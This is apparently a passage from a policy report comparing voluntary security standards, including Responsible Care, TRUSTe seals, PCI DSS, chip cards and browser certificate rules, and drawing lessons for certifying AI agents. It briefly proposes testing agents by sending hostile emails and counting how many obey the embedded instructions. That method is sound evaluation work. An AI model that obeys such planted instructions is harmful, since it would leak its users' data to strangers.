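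Audits can reverse the ranking. Suppose auditors catch paperwork with probability *p*, and a company that they catch loses the certificate's value. Paperwork then earns 3(1 − *p*) − 0.5 million dollars on average. This falls below 0.2 only when *p* exceeds about 77%, a demanding rate for an auditor who sees a sample of systems on one date. If being caught also costs a $5 million penalty, the company loses $8 million in total when it is caught, and the rate falls to about 29%. In general, real adoption wins when

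*p* > (control cost − private saving − paperwork cost) / (certificate value + penalty).

The other influences enter the same formula. Each row below changes one number in the original example.

| Change | Yearly gain from real adoption | Share of paperwork that auditors must catch |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.2m | More than 77% |
| $5m penalty for being caught | $0.2m | More than 29% |
| Company bears half of the losses, not 20% | $2.0m | More than 17% |
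| Shared tool halves the cost of the control | $2.2m | More than 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Auditing has to be strictest where the control is expensive and mostly protects other people. Where a company has good reasons to want the control anyway, occasional checks may be enough. The calculation leaves out motives other than money, such as an engineer's professional pride, which would lower the required audit rates somewhat.

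### Standards as clubs

Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, two political scientists, developed a theory of voluntary programmes based on the economics of clubs. A club good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, but that the owner can deny to outsiders, such as a toll bridge. In their *Green Clubs* (2013), the club good is the programme's reputation. Every member can advertise its membership without weakening anyone else's, and non-members can't advertise it at all. In return, members mainly have to follow the club's rules, and the public gets the cleaner air or safer product that results.

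A club's founders have to decide how strict its rules should be. Strict rules make membership more impressive but discourage firms from joining, and a club with few members may remain unknown. A lax club can recruit nearly every firm, but membership then no longer distinguishes them. Some programmes avoid the choice by using tiers, such as the LEED green building scheme's levels from Certified to Platinum. The founders also need ways to stop members from shirking. Potoski and Prakash call these "swords" and name audits, public disclosure and sanctions. They add that some members, especially small firms, break the rules because they lack the skill or staff to follow them, in which case training may do more good than punishment.

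AIUC-1 fits the theory best of the agent standards because only companies that pass can advertise its certificate. Like a club, the Frontier Model Forum has exclusive membership and some prestige, but members keep both even if they don't follow its brief on agents.

ISO 14001 provides some evidence that a voluntary standard with audits can change what companies do. Potoski and Prakash compared 3,709 US facilities, 151 of which were certified by the end of 2001. They first modelled which facilities joined, using their earlier compliance records, inspections, size and other traits. They then estimated that certification reduced the share of months a facility spent in violation of air pollution law by about 8 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 11%. This is a large effect for a standard that requires a management system rather than a particular level of pollution. The estimate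 depends on how well the model corrected for differences between facilities that joined and those that did not, and Potoski and Prakash had no direct evidence that the audits caused the improvement.

### What a group of rivals can agree on

In the theory, a club's founders choose how strict it is. In an industry consortium, the founders are companies that sell different products and have to agree with one another. For example, four developers might draft a rule that an email agent must get approval before it writes to an unknown address. The first sells to banks and already has this control. The second sells to consumers, who would find the requests irritating. The third supports the idea but needs a year to build it, and the fourth makes an agent that works overnight, when nobody is awake to approve its emails.

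If all four must consent, the bank supplier can't get the rule it wants. The group can delay the rule, exempt overnight agents, or say that developers should seek approval "where appropriate". The last option is the easiest to agree on, because each company can read it as describing its own product. Consensus tends to produce a text close to what the least willing member already accepts. A majority vote could produce a stricter text, but the outvoted members might leave. Reluctant members may also give way if they fear that a scandal or a new law would hurt them more than the rule would.

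Standards can also be vague for legitimate reasons, since a fixed rule may not suit every product. The chemical industry's codes were vague too. King and Lenox note that the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper or by redesigning a plant.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry created those codes under the name Responsible Care, which is probably the best-studied example of industry self-regulation. The Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) adopted the programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member had to follow more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed itself every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the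 industry checked these reports, and the association expelled no one.

King and Lenox tested the programme with the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Members were larger, better known and more polluting for their sector than non-members. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. That difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They found no sign that the programme had helped its members improve.

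The selection effect makes this result hard to interpret. Companies with stubborn pollution problems may have joined to get help, and they would have improved slowly anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this effect in a study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They looked for factors that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. In an example from their earlier draft, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme without directly making that plant cleaner.

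With this method, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel out roughly four years of progress. The size of the harm is uncertain, because in the draft, which used a smaller sample, some versions of the analysis showed increases of 7 to 9% in air pollution per employee and others showed no significant change. Membership may plausibly have caused the increase by shielding companies from outside pressure, which then fell on non-members. King and Lenox's data are consistent with this, since non-members sped up their improvement after 1990 and members did not.

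The same programme seems to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction. Matching members with similar non-members gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

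Members faced no stronger enforcement on accidents than on pollution, so enforcement can't explain the difference. It may instead depend on who bears the loss. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while toxic emissions mostly drift over other people. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) suggests that plants follow safety rules without an auditor because it is in their own interest. In terms of the invented example, a company that bears most of the losses only needs to learn what to do, which it can do from a code of practice.

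Some agent incidents mainly hurt the company that could have prevented them, such as when an agent deletes its owner's database or an intruder steals a developer's model. Others mainly hurt someone else, such as a customer whose records an agent forwards to a stranger. If the results from the chemical industry carry over to AI agents, an unenforced standard would do more to prevent deleted databases than leaked customer records.

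From 2005, the association required certification by outside auditors, after a weaker system of peer review. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. A small effect is possible, but these results make a large one unlikely.

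One reason may be that auditors certified that a company had a system for managing its performance, and a company could have one and still pollute more than its neighbours. The certificate also had less to add as regulation spread. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, laws and regulations covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. Andrew King has since argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes combine impartial checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

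Some differences between security and pollution could make a voluntary standard more effective for AI agents, and others could make it less effective. An auditor can test whether a mail agent sends files to strangers, which is more direct than judging a management system. The Frontier Model Forum also has six members rather than 160, so laggards should find it harder to hide from their peers. However, researchers could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law required plants to report their emissions. No comparable public record exists for data that agents leak, so a member that fell behind might escape notice for years. Attackers also adapt to a control once it is common, so an agent that passed a test last year may no longer be secure.

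### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe charged website owners a fee for a seal certifying their privacy practices. Companies founded it partly to prevent federal privacy rules, and in 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, endorsed private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and user complaints.

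Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether websites with the TRUSTe seal were more trustworthy than those without it. The data came from automated tests by the company SiteAdvisor, which gave each site a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs each site offered and scanned them for spyware. Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of about 528,000 popular sites without it. The gap remained after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and when the comparison was limited to sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. The 2011 journal version reports the same result.

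This is adverse selection, in which the firms with the most to hide are the most eager to buy certification. It seems to have developed gradually. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 failed the later tests, while 3.4% of those on its January 2006 list did. Reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and worse sites could then benefit from it by buying the seal. TRUSTe did little to stop them. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards without requiring any site to change its practices.

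TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and that Edelman's article contained errors. It said that two of the four sites he had singled out were no longer in its programme and that its database had listed a third by mistake. The objection about privacy has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how much email a site could send. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, had already argued that users took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

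TRUSTe had promised to recheck every certified site each year, but the FTC (2015) later alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). Consumer groups called the sum too low to deter anyone. The FTC answered that it was a significant portion of what TRUSTe had earned from the missing reviews, as MediaPost reported in *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The invented example supports the consumer groups, because a certifier that expects to be caught only occasionally has little to fear from a penalty smaller than its fees.

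BBBOnLine, a stricter rival, evaluated its applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's sample failed, though the numbers are too small to show that its sites were safer than average. It had issued 631 privacy certificates when it closed the programme to new applicants. Club theory predicts this trade-off between strictness and size.

TRUSTe is a closer precedent than Responsible Care for certifying agents, because buyers of an agent also rely on a seal as evidence of behaviour they can't observe. Companies that certify agents are also tempted to please the firms that pay them. Agent certificates have two advantages over TRUSTe's seal. Large buyers employ security staff who can question a weak certificate, which ordinary web users could not do, and AIUC-1 requires test attacks, whereas TRUSTe mostly accepted an applicant's word. An outsider could repeat Edelman's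 experiment by sending the same hostile emails to certified and uncertified agents and comparing how many of each obey the instructions in them.

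## Did the payment card industry's standards reduce breaches and fraud?

The payment card networks have written two security standards that they can enforce against millions of firms, which no AI consortium can yet do. One is the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a list of controls for every business that handles card data. It has more outside checks and stronger penalties than Responsible Care or TRUSTe had. The other is EMV (Europay, Mastercard and Visa), the technical standard for chip cards. It is hard to show that PCI DSS reduced breaches. Chips made cards much harder to counterfeit, but total US card fraud did not fall. PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) nevertheless offers payments as a model for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are discussing an industry body for testing and auditing AI.

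### How the card networks enforce PCI DSS

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB introduced PCI DSS in 2004, and a council they formed maintains it. The standard has 12 requirements on subjects such as network security, access control and testing. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) counts 79 more detailed items under them. Any business that stores, processes or transmits card data must comply, from banks to small online shops.

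The PCI Security Standards Council does not enforce its own standard, as its chief technology officer pointed out in *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018). Card networks and banks enforce it through contracts. To accept cards, a merchant needs an account with an acquirer, a bank that collects card payments on its behalf. The acquirer asks the merchant for proof of compliance, and must prove its own compliance to the card networks to remain a member. The networks can fine merchants that don't comply or stop them from taking cards, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2009).

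How a merchant proves compliance depends on its size. Every merchant fills in a self-assessment questionnaire and has its website scanned remotely each quarter. Merchants with more than 6 million card transactions a year also need an on-site audit, and those with between 1 and 6 million may need one. Most merchants are far smaller and never have an on-site audit. The council approves the scanning companies and auditors, but the merchant chooses and pays them.

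The House Committee on Homeland Security heard in 2009 that compliance could cost the largest merchants $18 million a year. Retailers complained that the card networks were making them guard data they didn't want. David Hogan of the National Retail Federation argued that the networks should stop requiring merchants to store card data, according to Retail IT Insights' *NRF Calls PCI Standards 'Elaborate Patch'*. Bennie Thompson, the committee's chairman, was troubled by testimony that the card companies cared more about moving the cost of fraud onto others than about improving their product.

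### How many firms keep the controls in place

Verizon, the telecoms company, employs PCI assessors and has tracked compliance since 2008. Its best-known figure is the share of firms that are "fully compliant". Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) explains that this figure comes from an interim check several months before the annual assessment. A firm passes the check only if every control that applies to it is in place, so firms whose controls have lapsed fail it even if they repair them in time for the annual assessment.

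| Year | Share passing the interim check |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% |
| 2014 | About 20% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | 52.5% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.3% |

The share of firms that kept all their controls in place ranged from a low of 11.1% to a peak of 55.4%, according to Verizon's *2019 Payment Security Report Executive Insights* (2019). The low is uncertain, because failure rates that Digital Transactions reported at the time imply that 11.1% was the following year's figure and that the true low was 7.5%. The 2014 figure comes from Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* (2015), and the 2015 figure from Information Security Buzz. After the peak, the share fell for three years running, which Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) attributes to a lack of long-term strategy and commitment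 from leaders. The share was below half from 2019 to 2023.

These firms are customers of Verizon's assessors and are not typical merchants. In the 2015 report, they were large multinationals in more than 30 countries (Violino, 2015). The samples are also small. In 2020, 75 of 173 firms passed, according to Verizon's *Methodology*, so the sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way. The rise from 2019 is too large to be only sampling error, but the share of Asia-Pacific firms in the sample had grown, which may explain some of it. Verizon also sells help with compliance, so it benefits if firms believe they are falling short.

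Even so, the figures are good evidence that many large firms treated compliance as an annual event. They most often failed the requirement to test security regularly, which takes continuous work. Verizon calls the prevailing approach to the then-current version of the standard "fire and forget".

The figures can't show what the same firms would have done without the standard. Nearly every business that takes cards has to comply, so there is no natural comparison group like the one for chemical plants. Some firms would have installed firewalls anyway, and others probably wouldn't have thought about protecting card data until a bank asked.

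### The certified firms that lost card data

Hannaford, an American grocery chain, received its PCI certificate on February 28, 2008. The day before, it had learned that criminals were using card numbers stolen from its network, according to documents obtained by the House Committee on Homeland Security. The intruders had installed malware on servers at every store to copy card data as customers paid.

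Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for merchants, disclosed a far larger theft in January 2009. It too had passed its assessment the year before, and Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies after the breach. Rahaman and colleagues recount that the retailer Target was officially compliant in 2013 when it lost the data of 40 million cards through insecure practices inside its network.

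The industry replies that such firms were not really compliant when the attackers got in. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) reports that the company investigated nearly 300 card breaches between 2010 and 2016, and that none of the victims was fully compliant at the time. The reply is reasonable up to a point, since the interim checks show how quickly controls lapse.

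The fact that none of the nearly 300 victims was compliant also looks like strong evidence that the standard works. In most of those years, between 11% and 55% of the firms Verizon assessed passed the interim check. If compliance made no difference and the victims resembled those firms, at least 30 of the victims should have been compliant.

However, the two groups were judged differently. Investigators know that an attacker got in and keep looking until they learn how, whereas assessors have no such clue. Verizon's 2020 assessments covered about 450 controls per firm, so there is nearly always something to find. If a firm kept each control working 99.5% of the time and lapses were independent, all 450 would be working at once only about a tenth of the time. Meeting some requirements, such as protecting all systems from malicious software, would also nearly amount to preventing every breach.

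It is hard to show that the standard doesn't work, because certified firms that are never breached count as evidence for it, while investigators who examine a breached firm find a lapse and withdraw the verdict that it was compliant. A fair test would record each firm's compliance status before any breach. Verizon could, for example, compare breach rates over the next 12 months between firms that passed an interim check and firms that failed it. A selection effect might still make the standard look more effective than it is, but the results could also count against it.

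The reply also doesn't show that the certificate is reliable evidence of security. A bank that accepts a merchant's certificate wants to know whether the merchant is secure now. If a firm can pass while thieves are copying its customers' cards, the bank learns little from the certificate, whether the fault lies in the standard or in the assessment.

### A test of the scanners

Rahaman and colleagues tested the assessment by building an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect. The rules required merchants to fix 26 of those 29 before they could be certified. The researchers then bought or tried scans from six companies, four of which the council had approved. After each scan, they fixed only what the company demanded and requested another scan, until the shop passed.

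All six companies certified the shop while it still had serious flaws. The researchers kept the companies anonymous because some forbid customers to publish test results, so this report refers to them by letter. C and D use the same scanning technology and gave the same results.

| Scanner | Price per year | Approved by the council? | Flaws found (of 29) | Fixes demanded | Flaws left after certification |
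|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2,190 | Yes | 21 | 21 | 7 |
| B | $250 | Yes | 16 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | $2,995 and $495 | Yes | 17 | 10 | 18 |
| E | $236 | No | 16 | 9 | 20 |
| F | $804 | No | 7 | 3 | 25 |

None of the six approved PCI scanners found the two places where an attacker could send commands to the shop's database through a login form. Those misses are understandable, because such flaws are hard to detect from outside, and four specialist website scanners did little better. But none of the PCI scanners reported that the shop sent passwords over an unencrypted connection, which is easy to check.

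The scanners' leniency is harder to excuse. All six detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but only A and B required a fix. At least five of the six broke the guidelines in some way.

A merchant that wants a certificate with the least work has a reason to prefer C or D to A, since they require half as many fixes. D is also much cheaper. The study doesn't show that merchants choose on this basis, but scanning companies, like TRUSTe, have an incentive to be lenient with the firms that pay them.

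The researchers then examined 1,203 live websites that took card payments, running only 17 of the tests to avoid disrupting the sites. At least one flaw that should have disqualified a site from certification appeared on 86% of them, and 43% had two or more. About 14% sent sensitive information without encryption, and 5% exposed a database port to the internet. The most common disqualifying flaw, found on 63% of sites, was running scripts from other companies without checking whether anyone had altered them. The 86% figure therefore depends heavily on one flaw that the researchers rated as medium in severity. They also had to assume that most of the sites held certificates, because banks require them.

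None of the live sites accepted the database's default password, used the weak encryption method that the researchers looked for or let visitors browse the server's folders. These problems may be absent because scanners reliably require merchants to fix them, or because modern software is safer by default. The study didn't cover the on-site audits that the largest merchants undergo, which may be better.

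### What version 4 changed

Version 4 of PCI DSS contains 64 new requirements and is the largest change since 2004, according to Verizon (2023). It fully replaced the previous version in March 2024, but most of the new requirements became mandatory only on March 31, 2025. Some of them require merchants to keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages and authorise each one, because criminals increasingly alter these scripts to copy card numbers as customers type them. These requirements address the flaw that Rahaman and colleagues found on most live sites six years earlier.

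The new version also puts more weight on whether a control achieves its purpose. That could help with the checklist problem, although it gives the assessor more to judge. Verizon wrote in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether the changes would make controls last. Fraud statistics can't yet answer that question either, because the Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025) covers 2023, before the new rules were in force.

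### How the chip liability shift worked

A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every transaction, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code each time, so a copied code can't be reused. This protects a payment only if the card has a chip and the shop's terminal can read it. Issuers (the banks that give out cards) and shops therefore each gain little from adopting chips until the other does.

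Other countries had often solved this with government pressure. Britain started introducing chip cards in 2002. The House Committee on Homeland Security heard that British losses on the transactions that chips protect fell by 67% between 2004 and 2007, from £219 million to £73 million. Counterfeit fraud affecting British customers still rose by 46% from 2006 to 2007, because criminals used copies of British cards in countries without chips, including the United States. A speaker in the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) said the United States had 47% of worldwide card fraud losses but only 30% of transactions.

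The US networks used liability. Before October 1, 2015, the issuer usually bore the loss when someone paid in a shop with a counterfeit card. After that date the loss depended on who had upgraded:

- If the issuer had put a chip in the card but the shop couldn't read it, the shop paid.
- If the shop could read chips but the card had none, the issuer paid.
- If both or neither had upgraded, the issuer still paid.

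EMV Connection's *What is the fraud liability shift and when is it?* says that the shift did not require anyone to adopt chip technology, and that those who didn't faced no penalty beyond liability for the resulting fraud. Petrol stations had until October 2020 before the shift applied to them.

The shift put heavy pressure on merchants to buy chip terminals. *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018) used data from merchants' payment processors to compare the year from October 2013 with the year after the shift. Merchants' loss rate from fraud on in-person signature payments rose sixfold. They lost more than $9 per $10,000 in sales on magnetic stripe payments, but only about 2 cents per $10,000 on chip payments. Most of this gap reflects who paid for the fraud rather than how much fraud there was, but a shop's own losses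 are what matter when it decides whether to buy terminals.

Some merchants that had bought new terminals still paid for fraud while they waited for the certification needed to process chips. The delays especially affected small and medium-sized merchants. Visa responded in 2016 by limiting which counterfeit losses issuers could pass on.

Adoption was still fast. Chip payments rose from under 5% of in-person credit and debit card spending in 2015 to almost 90% in 2022, according to *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration* (Hayashi, 2025). The figure excludes prepaid cards, which reached only 60%. By contrast, 15 years after PCI DSS was introduced, barely a quarter of Verizon's large customers passed the interim check. The comparison is a little unfair because PCI DSS involves hundreds of tasks, while installing a terminal is only one.

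### What happened to counterfeiting

Visa (2019) reported that counterfeit fraud fell by 87% at merchants that had upgraded to chip payments, and by 62% across all US merchants, between the quarter ending September 2015 and the quarter ending March 2019. The 62% figure is the better measure because criminals had good reason to take counterfeit cards to shops that hadn't upgraded. Visa also counted a merchant as upgraded only if at least 75% of its in-person payments used chips, so the 87% figure excludes shops that had chip terminals but often used the magnetic stripe instead.

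Independent data also show an early fall. Counterfeit cards accounted for 44% of US card fraud in 2015, according to Federal Reserve figures in Digital Transactions' *Counterfeiting's Reign As the King of U.S. Payment Fraud*. Their share was about 35% in 2016, and the Federal Reserve (2018) put that year's counterfeit fraud at $2.62 billion.

The fall did not last for every kind of card. Hayashi calculated fraud rates for ordinary debit cards from the Federal Reserve's surveys of large issuers. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, which traditionally relied on signatures, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points of in-person spending in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, then rose to 9.1 in 2021. On the smaller networks that traditionally ask for a PIN, it rose at first but had fallen from 3.2 to 1.7 by 2021. The rate in Australia and France was about 0.1.

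This doesn't necessarily contradict Visa, whose figures include credit cards and stop in early 2019. Hayashi also had to estimate how each network's spending was split between shops and the internet. Still, the result is poor given that chips are almost impossible to copy. Hayashi attributes it partly to American cards keeping their magnetic stripes. A criminal can copy the stripe onto a card with a deliberately broken chip, so that the terminal falls back on reading the stripe.

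Fraud with lost and stolen cards also almost tripled on the signature networks, from 1.6 to 4.5 basis points. Many countries had introduced chips together with PINs, which make a stolen card much less useful. The large US networks required a signature instead, and dropped that requirement in 2018.

### How much fraud moved online

A chip doesn't protect an online purchase, because the customer types in the card number. *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018) gives the clearest account of the first year, using Federal Reserve data from the card networks.

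| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| In-person fraud rate (basis points) | 12.17 | 9.34 |
| Remote fraud rate (basis points) | 15.45 | 18.71 |
| Overall fraud rate (basis points) | 13.55 | 13.46 |

Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, partly because remote spending grew. At the 2015 fraud rate, the extra spending would have added about $0.4 billion. The other $0.8 billion came from the higher rate and is almost exactly what shops saved. Taken alone, the figures suggest that nearly all the fraud that chips prevented in shops that year reappeared online.

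That is probably too high. In *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration*, Hayashi (2025) found that the online fraud rate for debit cards on the signature networks was already climbing before the shift, from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015. It rose by less than 2 basis points in the next two years, whereas many other countries had seen a sudden jump after adopting chips. Hayashi suggests that American criminals had less reason to move online because they could still exploit magnetic stripes and stolen cards in shops, and that American merchants had fairly good online defences. Her data exclude credit cards, whose fraud rates may have changed differently.

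Total fraud did not come down. According to the Federal Reserve, debit card fraud at large issuers cost 17.6 basis points of spending in 2023, compared with 7.8 in 2011. More than half of it was remote, and 17.5% was counterfeit. Some of the increase reflects the growth of online shopping, which has always had more fraud. Issuers' share of the losses also fell from 60% to 28%, while merchants' share rose from 38% to 50% and cardholders' from under 2% to 22%. Thompson's worry in 2009 that the card industry was mainly reallocating its costs looks at least partly justified.

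### Why the chip spread and the checklist lapsed

Chip use is easier to verify than PCI compliance. The record of each payment shows whether the terminal read the card's chip or its magnetic stripe, so a shop can't falsely claim to read chips, and every transaction can be checked without paying an auditor. A PCI assessor sees a merchant's systems once a year, if at all, and misses most of what matters because it happens between assessments.

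The losses also differ in timing and size. A shop without a chip terminal started paying for counterfeit fraud soon after October 2015, in small amounts proportional to the fraud. A merchant that lets its PCI controls lapse will usually notice nothing that year. It may eventually face a ruinous breach and a fine, but it can hope to avoid both, and it has a certificate in the meantime.

Assigning fraud losses worked only where the rule applied. It rewarded shops for installing chip terminals and issuers for adding chips to cards, but gave neither much reason to remove the magnetic stripe. It also didn't cover online fraud, most of which merchants already paid for, and criminals concentrated on these remaining gaps. The PCI DSS checklist covers more than the loss rule did, and it would be difficult to replace most of it with a single device.

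For AI agents, the chip approach would suit a deterministic control that both sides of a transaction can see. Suppose an agent buying goods had to attach a signed record of its user's approval. The agent's developer would bear the loss from a fraudulent order if the agent didn't supply the record, and the shop would bear it if it couldn't check the record. The card networks could impose such a rule because they had contracts, directly or through banks, with everyone involved, but no similar network connects everyone affected when an email agent leaks a supplier's contract.

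## What happened when browsers, mail providers and network operators set security rules?

The card networks enforce their standards through contracts, but a company can also enforce a standard by deciding what its own software accepts. Browser makers do this to the companies that vouch for websites, and large mail providers do it to bulk senders. Internet network operators have similar rules, but nobody can exclude the operators that ignore them. Exclusion made the rules much harder to ignore, but mainly the parts that browser makers and mail providers could check from outside.

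### How a website proves its identity

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser has to check that the server belongs to the bank. The server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the bank's domain name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority issues the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Fotouhi Tehrani, Hiesgen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Call to Reconsider Certification Authority Authorization (CAA)* that authorities can generally certify any domain. A careless authority can therefore help a criminal impersonate a bank that has never been its customer.

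Browser and operating system makers each keep a list of the certificate authorities they trust. If an authority is not on Chrome's list, Chrome users who visit its customers' sites see a full-page warning. Few website owners would pay for a certificate that triggers this warning, so removal from a major browser's list more or less ends an authority's public business.

Certificate authorities and browser makers negotiate the rules in the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group that set its Baseline Requirements for certificates in 2011. A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers and other software suppliers. Browser makers then require authorities to follow the rules to stay on their lists of trusted authorities.

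### How browser makers overrode a vote

A long dispute over how many days a certificate should last is the best test of who holds power in the Forum. A certificate records what was true on the day it was issued, and the domain may later change hands. Authorities can revoke a certificate early, but browsers have no reliable way to detect this. Shorter lifetimes reduce the time an outdated or revoked certificate can be misused, but they require the authorities' customers to renew more often.

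In February 2017, certificate authorities voted 24 to 1 against a shorter limit on certificate lifetimes, and browser makers split two against two, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). The forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that two years later all seven software makers supported cutting the maximum from about two years to one, while 11 authorities voted for the cut and 20 against. The proposal failed, which would normally end the matter in an industry group that needs its members' consent.

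Apple then told the Forum that it would enforce a limit of 398 days itself from September 2020, and Google supported the move, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 49 Meeting in Bratislava* (2020). Besides having its devices reject longer certificates, Apple could penalise an authority that issued one, up to removing it from the list. One member had assumed that Apple would only reject the certificates until others corrected him, as he recounted in the Forum's *Apple's announcement on 1 year certs during F2F*.

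The next vote, in April 2025, was on a proposal from Apple to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages to 47 days by March 2029. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) lists 25 authorities and all four browser makers in favour, none against and five authorities abstaining. Six of the authorities that had opposed a one-year limit in 2019, including GlobalSign and GoDaddy, now voted for a limit about an eighth as long. They may have switched because software had made renewal easier, or because they saw little point in opposing a rule that Apple could impose anyway. The votes alone don't show which reason mattered more.

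The change took effect in May 2025, as Zacharopoulos (2025) announced in *Results of Review Period*. The first cut in certificate lifetimes reached customers this year. The certificate authority SSL.com has issued 198-day certificates since March 2026, according to its *398-Day Browser Limit for SSL/TLS Certificates Begins September 1, 2020*. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027.

### Public logs and the removal of Symantec and Entrust

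Browser makers can act against bad certificates only if somebody finds them. Google started Certificate Transparency in 2013 to make them easier to find. It relies on public logs that anyone can add a certificate to, but nobody can delete one without being detected. When a certificate authority submits a new certificate, it receives a signed timestamp, and browsers such as Chrome look for the timestamp before they trust the certificate. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

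Gasser (2018) explains that the logs can greatly shorten the time before someone notices an attack, though they do not stop it. The logs are also close to complete. *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) considers it safe to assume that any certificate a browser accepts appears in at least one log. Anyone can examine an authority's entire output at any time without asking permission, which a payment card assessor cannot do.

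Public scrutiny led Chrome to stop trusting certificates from Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities. In January 2017 a post on a Mozilla discussion group drew attention to a series of questionable Symantec certificates. An investigation then found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known of security weaknesses at those organisations for some time, according to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Chrome withdrew its trust in stages, ending in October 2018, and Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert. Symantec's brands were behind about one in twelve of the certificates in use in mid-2017, so even a very large authority could be removed. But the process took 21 months, because abrupt removal would have broken many websites.

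Entrust lost Chrome's trust over a pattern of smaller failures. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (June 2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Chrome stopped trusting certificates that Entrust issued after November 11, 2024, but continued to trust earlier ones until they expired. It used the logs' timestamps to tell old certificates from new ones. The penalty therefore fell mostly on Entrust's future sales rather than on its existing customers.

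Google did the same to Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary from August 2025, according to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). Chunghwa was still voting on the rules a year later, in the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026), so membership in the group that writes the standard does not protect an authority from the companies that enforce it.

Governments can limit this power. The European Union's digital identity law requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from state-supervised providers. Browser makers objected that they might have to trust providers that failed their own audits. *OpenID for European Digital Identity* notes that the law's final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures only in exceptional circumstances.

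### Did the certificates improve?

*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar, Wang and colleagues, 2018) measured how well certificate authorities followed the written standards. It ran 220 automatic checks, based on the Baseline Requirements and a related internet standard, on 240 million certificates. The share with at least one error fell from 12.4% of certificates issued in 2012 to 2.9% in 2014 and 0.02% in 2017.

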